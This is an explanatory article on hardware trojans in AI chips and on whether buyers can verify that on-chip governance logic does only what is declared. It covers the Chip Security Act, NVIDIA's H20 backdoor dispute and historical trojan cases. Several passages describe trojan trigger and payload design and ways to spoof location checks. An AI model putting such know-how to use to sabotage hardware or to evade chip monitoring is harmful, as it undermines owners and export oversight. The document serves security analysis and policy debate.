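# Hardware trojans and verifying that AI chips contain only the governance logic they declare

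## How an AI chip is made and what governance logic on it would do

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, undeclared change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. Its trigger activates under a chosen condition, and its payload then leaks data, weakens a protection or stops the chip. Trojans became relevant to AI policy once researchers proposed adding governance logic to AI chips, meaning circuits and firmware that report on or restrict how the owner uses the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), introduced the idea as "on-chip governance mechanisms" and held that these require neither secret monitoring nor back doors. That may well be true of the proposals, but a designer who can add a declared function to a chip can also add an undeclared one, and a foreign buyer would have to find it in a finished chip with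 tens of billions of transistors. Whether the buyer could do so depends a good deal on how chips are made, since different people have an opportunity to alter the chip at each step.

### From specification to server

NVIDIA's Blackwell, launched in 2024, is an example of an AI accelerator, a processor that performs the many multiplications and additions in a neural network in parallel. NVIDIA designs its chips but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips from a designer's layout. Blackwell's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, according to heise online's *Blackwell*.

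The designer's architects first write a specification of what the chip must do. The engineers work from an internal version, but a buyer can read only the published one. Anything the chip can do that the published specification omits is an undeclared function, whether or not anyone added it maliciously.

Engineers then describe the chip in code, using a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code defines how the contents of each register change with every tick of the clock. Designers also buy finished blocks, such as a memory interface, from other firms and join them to their own. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, treats this step as a separate stage. An extra function could therefore enter the code through an engineer at NVIDIA or at a supplier.

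Design software translates the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and their connections. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. NVIDIA's staff run these programs, but other companies sell them. Anyone who can edit the netlist file or tamper with the software can change the chip without touching the code that reviewers read. Such changes are possible in practice. Rekhi and colleagues cite two research groups that inserted trojans into netlists and a third that inserted them into a finished layout.

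The designer sends the layout to the foundry as a data file. The foundry uses this file to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer, and a lithography machine projects these patterns one after another onto a silicon wafer. The design can still change at this stage for ordinary reasons. In 2024 NVIDIA altered the Blackwell mask to raise the yield, the share of usable chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024). A verifier who had approved the earlier layout would have had to examine the new layers. People at the foundry with access to the layout data, the masks or the process could also add circuitry of their own.

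After fabrication, the foundry or a contractor cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and mounts the good ones in packages. Someone must also load secret data, especially the cryptographic keys the chip will later use to identify itself. Rekhi and colleagues call this step provisioning and say that nobody can add a trojan circuit from then on. They still count testing as one of the critical stages, because a corrupt tester can let a compromised chip pass.

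That argument concerns circuits, but a chip can be changed in other ways for as long as it exists. A server maker builds the packages into a machine, such as an NVIDIA Blackwell system that connects 72 accelerators with 36 Grace central processors. A dealer could swap one chip for another before delivery, and an update can replace the firmware at any time afterward.

Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat of trojan insertion at 10 on their scale when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all conspire, 8 when only the designer and integrator do, and 6 when only the integrator and manufacturer do. These scores are relative rankings rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound enough. A designer knows the chip's internals and can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into someone else's layout, where it is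 easier to detect. A state that buys an American AI chip but distrusts the US government will suspect the designer first, the insider whom Rekhi and colleagues rank as the most dangerous.

### Silicon, fuses and firmware

A function in silicon consists of transistors and wires that the masks define. It is the same in every chip made from those masks, and changing it requires new masks and a new production run. Firmware is code that small processors on the chip run. It is stored in rewritable memory, so the manufacturer can replace it after the sale. Fuses are tiny links that the factory can blow once, after the circuits are complete, to write permanent data. Two chips with identical layouts can therefore hold different keys or have different features switched on.

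The H100, NVIDIA's accelerator from the generation before Blackwell, combines all of these in its root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the firmware before it runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the factory fuses keys into the processor, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware at every start. The circuits determine whose firmware can run, and the firmware determines much of what the chip does, so the holder of the signing key can give the chip new functions years after an inspector has looked at its circuits.

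The difference also affects which governance logic would arrive first. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers on hardware that already has a secure start-up, while significant changes to the chip's design could take several years to reach production. CNAS suggested that early operating licences could reach exported chips as a firmware update, and estimated that adequate protection against physical tampering would take leading firms 18 months to four years. The earliest governance logic would then be largely code, and even a perfect picture of the chip's circuits would not show what that code does.

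### What the governance functions do

Ansari counts twenty mechanisms for governing AI hardware, but several of them, such as export controls and cloud billing records, need nothing on the chip. The proposals that do need something there mostly come down to attestation, location verification, usage reporting and licensing. (Limits on how many chips can work together in one cluster are a further idea.)

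Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running, and most of the other functions rely on it. Current products already have it. In NVIDIA's description of its Fleet Intelligence service, a program on the server collects measurements from the accelerator, which signs them with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root of trust. An NVIDIA service then compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the firmware is what NVIDIA released, but it provides no evidence about whether the chip contains additional circuits. The check also requires the buyer to trust NVIDIA, because NVIDIA supplies the reference values.

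Location verification adds a clock. A landmark server in a known place sends the chip a challenge; the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after *t* seconds places the chip within a distance of

*d* = *ct*/2

from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds gives a radius of 1,500 kilometres, and several servers together narrow the region. The bound is firm, but it is also loose, because congestion and roundabout routes lengthen the delay. Estimates that correct for ordinary internet traffic are tighter and easier to cheat: O’Gara and colleagues note that an owner with a fast private line could make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. The method also fails altogether if the owner can extract the private key and load it into a device somewhere else.

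A form of this is already in use. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* cited people familiar with a prototype, who said that round-trip times to NVIDIA's attestation servers could give an approximate location. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing ("neoclouds"). The tool covered more than 100,000 accelerators by then, and its records are meant for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Its agent is open-source server software that only reads data from the accelerator. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also provide for locating chips but not for disabling them,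 according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

For usage reporting, a meter on the chip counts a measure of work, such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the readings. A regulator could use the readings to check whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power, among other things. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for governance against a hostile owner, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were originally meant for debugging.

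A licensing scheme goes further and makes the chip's operation depend on a licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The issuing authority signs a licence for a certain amount of work on one particular chip. The chip checks the signature against a public key in unmodifiable memory, compares the device number with its own and rejects licences older than the last one it accepted. These checks prevent the owner from forging a licence or using one twice. Once the meter has counted the permitted work, the throttle shuts the chip down or slows it. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND that Ansari summarises, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance.

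Such a mechanism can be small. Ansari also describes a design by James Petrie with thousands of separate security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences and can halt a piece of essential logic. Each block takes about 40,000 of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or one in two million. Ten thousand blocks would take up half a per cent. Petrie's blocks would be declared, but an undeclared licence check could be just as small, so a verifier would have to be able to find something of that size.

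Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, but says on-chip metering and built-in off-switches still require research and development.

### Trojans, bugs, kill switches and test functions

A buyer may object to many things on a chip that are not trojans. The Blackwell mask change, for example, came from a bug, which is a flaw that nobody intended. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, said the chip worked but a design flaw kept the yield low, and he called this "100% NVIDIA's fault", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. A bug can do as much harm as a trojan, particularly if an attacker learns of it before the manufacturer does.

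A declared kill switch is deliberate governance logic. It may be very unwelcome to the owner, but the specification describes it, so the buyer can decline the purchase. The same circuit is an undeclared function if the specification omits it, and a trojan if someone added it covertly. NVIDIA denies that its accelerators contain kill switches, back doors or hardware tracking technology, which is a declaration that a verifier would want to test.

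Engineers commonly build a test function called a scan chain into a chip, linking its internal registers so that the factory can set and read them. Without something like it, manufacturing faults would be very hard to find. However, Rekhi and colleagues list access to the scan chain among the ways an attacker can extract a chip's design secrets. Public documentation may leave out the details of such test functions. An undocumented one is undeclared, but it is not a trojan, because the designer included it openly within the company and for a legitimate reason.

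An inspector can at best work out what a group of gates does, not why someone put it there. A capable saboteur would presumably prefer a trojan that could pass for a mistake or for test circuitry. The buyer therefore has to search for every kind of undeclared function and ask about motives afterwards.

### The three claims that a verification must establish

To show that a chip does only what its designer declared, a verifier has to establish that:

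1. the design contains only what the designer declared;
2. the manufactured chip matches the design;
3. the chip in the rack, with its firmware, is one of those that the verifier checked.

"Design" here includes everything up to the layout file sent to the foundry, so a clean hardware description is not enough to establish the first claim if a tool or an employee later altered the netlist.

Any two of the claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose a designer declares that a chip answers location challenges and cannot stop itself, but all of a buyer's chips stop during a political crisis. The designer may have hidden a licence check in the netlist. If the foundry reproduced the layout faithfully and the buyer received exactly the chips and firmware that the verifier had examined, only the first claim was false. Alternatively, the layout may have been clean, but someone at the foundry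 added an off-switch to a mask. The right chips with the right firmware were still installed, but they did not match the design, so only the second claim was false. Finally, the design may have been clean and the chips may have matched it, but a firmware update added the licence check after the inspection. In that case, only the third claim was false.

All three cases look the same to the buyer, whose machines stop working. Attestation would not have warned the buyer. The firmware was genuine in the first two cases, and in the third the check would have passed if the designer had signed the update and added it to the reference values.

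## Why critics fear that a mandated mechanism could hide undeclared functions

Much of the opposition to on-chip governance concerns cost and reliability. A further objection is that when a government orders a declared mechanism into AI chips, it becomes easier for someone to add an undeclared function as well. NVIDIA, Chinese regulators and policy analysts have each put forward parts of this objection, though seldom the whole of it. In full, it would run roughly as follows:

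1. A mandate puts a privileged circuit, one that the owner's software cannot overrule, into every exported AI chip.
2. This circuit gives cover to additions beside it, because inspectors already expect to find something there.
3. Outsiders cannot see where the declared function ends and an addition begins.
4. A government that can compel a company to include the mechanism may also be able to compel it to keep quiet about an addition.
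5. Therefore, a buyer has good reason to suspect a chip with a mandated mechanism, and no way to settle the suspicion.

The conclusion is about suspicion, so it could be true even if no AI chip contains a backdoor (a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections). Suspicion was enough to cause a dispute between NVIDIA and the Chinese government in 2025.

### The dispute over the H20

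The dispute followed a set of American proposals. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters verify the location of their AI chips. At about the same time Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that NVIDIA's products already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

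In July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could track a user's location or be disabled remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the agency demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor.

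NVIDIA replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that its accelerators had any such functions and argued that nobody should add them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that the post appeared in English and Chinese, so Reber was presumably addressing both Washington and Beijing.

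Reber's argument was mostly about security. A kill switch in the hardware is a single point of failure, since anyone who learns to operate it can stop the chips that have it, and the owner cannot remove it. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger, and Reber thought it perverse to start adding flaws on purpose. He did not object to features such as finding a lost phone, because these are optional software that the user controls. This is a good argument against a remote kill switch. It is weaker against a location check, which cannot stop the chip, and it provides no evidence about what the H20 contains.

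Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It offered users strong encryption but gave the government access through key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. According to NVIDIA, researchers found fundamental flaws that would have let malicious parties tamper with the system, and the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on privacy and sovereignty, while American companies lost business. Clipper is an imperfect parallel for AI chips because the government announced what it was for, so the public was rejecting a declared function. It is good evidence that foreign buyers may avoid American hardware with a government function, but weak evidence that such a function would conceal others. Clipper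 also gave access to private communications, whereas a location check reports only where a chip is.

Nobody appears to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. According to the press and CSIS, the regulator based its case on what American experts had said about the chips, and their remarks have an ordinary explanation. A chip that can sign messages with its own key can support a location check once someone writes the software. TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated such software by December 2025. Remote disabling needs no secret circuit either, since a signed firmware update could in principle stop the chip. The experts may well have been right about what the hardware could do, but that does not show that NVIDIA hid anything in it.

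The lack of evidence for a trojan in NVIDIA's chips is a weak reason to think there isn't one. China had the chips and a strong motive to publicise a discovery, but a well-designed trojan is hard to find. NVIDIA's denial adds little, since NVIDIA is the party under suspicion.

Both sides also had an interest in what they claimed. NVIDIA had said that its revenue forecast would have been roughly $8 billion higher without the halt in H20 sales, according to Tom's Hardware. It needed to convince Chinese customers that its chips were clean and persuade American legislators to leave the chips alone, and Reber's post served both purposes. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a public summons over the H20 helps domestic designers such as Biren and Moore Threads whether or not the chip contains a backdoor. CSIS points out that Beijing has used earlier US export controls to justify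 large investments in these firms, and expects it to present even limited tracking as American overreach.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton's original Chip Security Act would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from the Republican representative Bill Huizenga, extended the deadline to a year but still specifically required location verification.

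Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, states the requirement more broadly. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other the Secretary names. Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year.

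Despite its name, a chip security mechanism does not have to be on the chip. The 2026 text allows four ways to comply:

| Way of complying | What the chip itself would need |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site | Nothing new |
| Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable | Nothing new |
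| Location checks by timed signals from a trusted landmark server | Secure software or firmware |
| Any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the mechanism |

(The bill calls the statements in the second row "attestations", but a company makes them, not a chip.)

Companies may well choose the signal method. Infobae, relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described it as the hardest option to evade and reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found it to be the cheapest. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading accelerator costs upwards of $500 million.

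The 2026 text also contains limits relevant to the critics' fear. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area), or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. But this wording does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them. In a second stage, Commerce would study enhanced mechanisms, including methods of preventing unauthorised use, and could then require them. The 2025 draft would have obliged the Secretary to impose any enhancement that the study identified, whereas Huizenga's later version leaves the decision to the Secretary. The Act would not order anyone to build a mechanism into a chip that blocks its use, but it seems to leave room for a later administration to ask for one.

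The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, while the Trump administration had discussed it with legislators but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final package. People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the Act was not law, and its final wording may differ from the June text. But passage is likely, because Congress has passed a defence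 bill every year for half a century.

The same package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard. All three would govern who may buy or use the technology, and none depends on adding anything to a chip.

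According to Infobae, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that in 2027 he would propose a bill to license the operation of advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Unlike the Chip Security Act, his scheme needs chips that can refuse to work, which is much closer to what Reber warned against in 2025.

### The industry's objection and NVIDIA's change of course

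In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act. Its president, John Neuffer, said that members could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and warned that rushed legislation could undermine global trust in American chips. The warning about trust is the commercial version of critics' fear of hidden functions. The term "on-chip" fits Cotton's original bill better than the June 2026 text, under which a company could comply through inspections instead.

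Evidence has weakened the claim that the technology might be infeasible. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that of course the company could comply, though they never put this in writing and NVIDIA did not confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology be validated at global scale before the law takes effect, because that would require deploying it.

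NVIDIA's decision of 30 November 2026 to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some neoclouds abroad weakened the claim further. According to CBS News, the company will also check customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. The affected customers can no longer decline the software, although Reber's post had defended tracking features as optional and controlled by the user. The requirement does not contradict NVIDIA's denial of kill switches, however, because the tool only reads data.

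NVIDIA's changed interests probably explain the move better than any change in the technology. In August 2025, NVIDIA was trying to sell H20s to Chinese buyers who feared tracking. By late 2026, it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there, although less advanced products still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in a single quarter, as Eastland reported. Three congressional committees were also about to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how its chips had reached China. NVIDIA now had more to lose in Washington by refusing to track chips than in Beijing by agreeing.

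### How well the steps of the argument hold

The Chip Security Act, at least in its June 2026 form, would not put a privileged circuit into every chip. Audits and company statements need no new circuits. A location check needs a chip that can sign its replies, and recent accelerators can already do that. TRT World describes NVIDIA's location software as an update that relies on the chips' existing confidential-computing functions, which protect data while the chip is processing it. The Act also limits its first rule to techniques feasible on the day it becomes law. Major design changes typically take two to three years, according to CSIS, so new circuits would come too late for that rule.

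Supporters can also reply that AI chips already contain privileged circuits, such as the H100's root of trust. This weakens the case against a mandate for location checks, because the mandate would add little to them. It does not reassure buyers much, since they had reason to worry about those circuits before anyone proposed a mandate. The reply applies less well to Foster's licensing scheme. Although the scheme's first version might consist only of firmware, it would give some part of every licensed chip a new power to stop the owner from using the chip.

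A licensing mechanism gives much more cover to hidden additions than a tracking mechanism does, because it includes a circuit that can halt the chip. An inspector who finds such a circuit will normally want to know why it is there, but a declared licence check already explains it. A saboteur also no longer has to build a payload. They only need to add a second, hidden trigger for the declared off-switch, and that trigger could be far smaller than the switch itself. This seems to be the critics' most serious technical point.

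A location check offers less cover for a hidden function, because a circuit can sign a message without having any connection that could stop the chip. But it does open a channel from outside. The server's challenge would typically be a random number, which an observer could not tell from a secret value that a hidden trigger was waiting for. CSIS notes that many data centres have intermittent or no internet access, some of them deliberately, and their owners would have to open a new connection. Critics of the Act warn that such "calling home" could give attackers an opening for surveillance or sabotage. The added risk is much smaller for a cloud company whose machines are online anyway. Existing chips also give a saboteur plenty of cover already, because their test functions and firmware updates have legitimate access to sensitive parts of the design.

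Outsiders have trouble seeing where a declared function ends. The standard reply is that experts can examine an open specification. NVIDIA has moved toward this by making its Fleet Intelligence agent open source, which lets operators audit what it collects, as Converge Digest notes. This is an advantage of putting the mechanism in software, but the agent takes its readings from firmware and circuits beneath it, and reading all of the agent's code does not show what those do.

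An open specification also cannot show that a chip contains nothing beyond the declared mechanism, though it lets experts judge whether that mechanism is safe and gives inspectors something to compare the chip with. Some designers have gone further and published the complete design of a root of trust. Huizenga's 2026 text does not require even a specification to be published. Congress could add that requirement, and buyers might then know more about an AI chip's privileged parts than they do without a mandate.

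The fear that the government could compel silence about a mechanism is the hardest part of the argument to test, because a successful secret order would leave no public trace. The June 2026 text gives the government no power to issue such an order, and requires Commerce to propose its first rules publicly and seek comments. But it allows a classified annex to the reports in which Commerce identifies the mechanisms it plans to require. It also applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which shields from public disclosure certain information that companies give the department. Neither provision concerns hidden circuits, though a suspicious foreign official could cite both.

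The greater problem with the critics' argument is that if the US government can force or persuade NVIDIA to hide a function, it can do so without a mandate, in a chip with no governance logic. It might even prefer to, since foreign inspectors would know from a public mandate where to look first. A mandate could still make a secret request easier, because officials and chip engineers would be in regular contact about security functions. But China had much the same grounds for suspecting NVIDIA's chips before anyone in Congress proposed tracking them.

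## How a hardware trojan works

A hardware trojan has to stay inactive while engineers test the chip, then act when its author wants it to. The trigger controls when it acts, and the payload does the harm. Someone who examines the circuit may see either part as a few gates with no obvious purpose, but just running the chip will normally reveal nothing until the payload acts.

### What a trigger waits for

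The simplest trigger compares the signals on a group of wires with one fixed value and fires when they match. On an AI accelerator, the wires might carry incoming data or memory addresses. The attacker chooses a value that ordinary work almost never produces and later sends it deliberately, for example inside a file the chip has to process. A trigger can also require several values in a fixed order. This makes an accidental match far less likely, but the circuit then needs a little memory to track how much of the sequence has arrived.

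Both kinds of trigger require someone to get data to the chip. Another kind counts clock ticks instead, so it would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. A 56-bit counter that ticks a billion times a second takes about 2.3 years to fill, long after most buyers have finished testing. But the attacker cannot control the date it activates, and the count restarts whenever the chip loses power, unless the trojan has somewhere to store it.

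Other triggers respond to a physical condition such as temperature or supply voltage. Accelerators have sensors for these, and a dishonest designer could connect a trigger to one. (A foundry can also build analog triggers, which use electrical effects instead of ordinary logic.) A physical trigger is risky for the attacker because a heavy workload, or factory tests at different temperatures and voltages, could set it off by accident.

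### What a payload could do to an AI accelerator

*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts payloads by whether they change the chip's function, leak information, deny service or reduce performance. It makes sense for a buyer of AI chips to treat weakened protections as a separate category, because they are a change of function that may do no harm until someone exploits it.

A trojan that leaks data threatens any secret that passes through the chip. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets, model parameters and intermediate results among the assets to protect on an accelerator. The private key in the root of trust would be much easier to steal because it is so small. If a trojan could leak one bit a second, perhaps by slightly varying the chip's power use, it would leak a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes, and a thief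 could use that key to defeat a location check. Leaking a model with a trillion one-byte parameters at the same rate would take about 250,000 years, so a thief who wanted the model would need a fast connection, which the owner might notice.

A payload can weaken a protection to prepare for a later attack. It might switch off the checks that separate one cloud customer's data from another's, or make the root of trust accept firmware signed with a second key. The chip would still produce correct results in the meantime. Such a payload could also work against the government that ordered the governance logic, for example by making a usage meter undercount or a licence check always succeed.

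A degraded chip works more slowly or makes mistakes. Accelerators in a large training run repeatedly wait for one another, so one slow chip can hold up many others. Occasional arithmetic errors might be harder to trace, since training tolerates some imprecision and chips without trojans also fail sometimes. The saboteur may not need to add logic to degrade a chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) distinguishes functional trojans, which add or remove components, from parametric ones, which thin a wire or weaken a transistor so that the chip fails under heavy load. AI training can keep a chip under heavy load for weeks, so the owner could easily mistake the effects of a parametric trojan for ordinary wear.

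A payload that disables the chip is a secret kill switch of the kind NVIDIA denies having built. It is the easiest payload to notice once it has disabled the chip, but until then the chip behaves exactly like a clean one.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger waits for one particular 64-bit value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester who tries random ones needs 2⁶⁴ attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, that takes

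2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years.

A day of testing would have about one chance in 210,000 of hitting the 64-bit trigger. Testing 1,000 identical chips at once would reduce the average time to seven months, so a determined state could just about manage it. But each extra bit doubles the average time, and finding a 128-bit trigger with a single chip would take about 10²² years.

The saboteur would also prefer the longer value because it is less likely to set off the trojan by accident. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators that each process a billion random values a second, a 64-bit trigger would go off by accident about once every two days. Real data are not random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The longer comparison needs only on the order of a hundred more gates.

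The 585-year figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tester knows which wires the trigger monitors, can put any value on them, and would notice the payload, none of which is likely in practice. In 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues calculated in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* that even a modest processor, with 16 registers, two small caches and 300 pins, has at least 2 to the power of 655,872 internal states, so no test could cover more than a minute fraction of them.

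Ordinary product tests look for design errors and manufacturing defects, not trojans. Before manufacture, engineers simulate the design to check that it does what the specification requires. After manufacture, the factory loads patterns into the chip through the scan chain and compares the results with what design software predicts from the netlist. This works well for finding broken gates, but if someone added a trojan before this stage, the predictions come from a netlist that includes it, and the tests merely confirm that the trojan's gates work. Other tests try to activate a trojan, but they need the netlist, according to *HOACS* (2024), a paper on off-the-shelf processors, and buyers of finished chips rarely have it.

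### The malicious processor of 2008

King and colleagues at the University of Illinois also built trojans. They edited the hardware description code of the Leon3, a processor whose design is public, as a dishonest engineer or supplier could. They then loaded the altered design onto a programmable chip, where it ran Linux.

Earlier trojans mostly did one fixed job. A design from IBM, for example, used 406 gates only to make an encryption circuit leak its key. King and colleagues wanted hardware that would support many attacks, with the details left to software.

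Researchers built one trojan by altering a processor's memory management unit, which keeps programs out of memory they have no right to use. Once a chosen sequence of bytes had passed through the processor, the unit stopped checking. An ordinary program could then find its own record in the operating system's memory and give itself full control of the machine. The change added 959 gates to the original processor's 1,787,958, an increase of 0.05 per cent.

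The second change added a hidden mode in which the processor ran instructions from a reserved part of its cache that was hidden from all other software. The attacker sent the machine an unsolicited network packet. Linux inspected the packet before discarding it, and the inspection set off the trigger, which made the trojan load the packet's contents as secret firmware. This firmware let the attacker log in to any account with a password they chose. In a simulation, the mode also supported a program that collected users' passwords and sent them out over the network. The hidden mode took 1,341 gates and added 117 lines to the original 11,195 lines of code.

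Antivirus software or a secure operating system would not have helped, because both depend on the processor to carry out their instructions. An inspector who found the extra circuit would have learned little about its purpose, since the attacker could choose the purpose later and change it by sending another packet.

The trojan also did not slow the processor's clock. King and colleagues found that a break-in through the hidden mode slowed other programs by 1.34 per cent on average. An intruder who logged in to an unaltered machine with the real password slowed them by 1.32 per cent, so nearly all of the delay came from what the intruder did after logging in. When they left the hidden mode on permanently, the slowdown rose to 13 per cent, which a careful owner might well notice.

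The experiment is limited evidence about AI chips because the processor was small and slow, and nobody manufactured the altered version. *InfoWorld* wrote, in a passage reprinted in the University of Illinois' *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*, that the attack would take a lot of work in the real world but would be "virtually undetectable". The work would be an obstacle mainly for outsiders, since a designer already has the access they would struggle to get. A larger chip also makes the addition easier to hide. At four transistors per gate, 1,341 gates would make up about one part in 15 million of an H100's transistors. An accelerator does not run Linux, but it contains small processors that run firmware, and a similar change to one of those could undermine the root of trust.

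A trojan inserted at the design stage is also harder to detect than one inserted at the foundry. Every chip made from the masks contains it, so a buyer can't find it by comparing the chips with one another. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy supply chains, raises this problem and concludes that the verifier needs a reference traceable to an auditable design.

### The military chip of 2012

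Four years later, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) claimed in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that they had found a backdoor in a commercial chip, the ProASIC3. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. Actel designed it, and Actel's successor, Microsemi, sold it for military, aerospace and industrial use. The manufacturer promised that nobody could read a customer's design back out of a configured chip.

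Skorobogatov and Woods sent commands to the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming, and found functions that no public document described. A secret key protected these functions. They extracted the key in 32 hours by measuring small variations in the chip's power consumption with a technique they had developed, and estimated that standard equipment would have taken 2,000 years. The key opened an undocumented test and debugging mode, and after more reverse engineering they could read out customers' designs. In an early draft, they called this the first real-world detection of a backdoor in a military-grade chip of this type.

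Microsemi replied that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reported. It said the hidden functions were an internal facility for factory testing, which it had disabled in every chip it shipped and which only someone with the customer's passcode could enter. It also complained that it could not check the claims because the researchers had not contacted it, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*.

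The researchers answered that the same key worked on every chip in four product families. They said that the passcode protected the hidden mode only if the customer had blown a special fuse that Microsemi did not tell customers about, and that they could extract the passcode too (Schneier on Security, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, 2012).

Robert Graham, a security researcher, criticised both sides in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012). He thought Microsemi was avoiding the main point, that someone had read out data the company had called unreadable. But he saw no evidence of malice, and suspected that customers were shipping products without the chip's highest security setting. He also accused the researchers of stirring up fear of China. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denied having blamed China, although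 a letter on the same page calls the device an American military chip "manufactured in China". He also said Microsemi had since confirmed to him that the hidden functions were the factory test interface.

That explanation is probably right. Skorobogatov and Woods themselves found traces of the functions in the manufacturer's design software, which would be very odd if a foundry had added them secretly. The functions were certainly undeclared, but nobody has shown that they were a trojan. The harm to a customer who relied on the promise of secrecy was the same either way, and only a redesigned chip could remove it.

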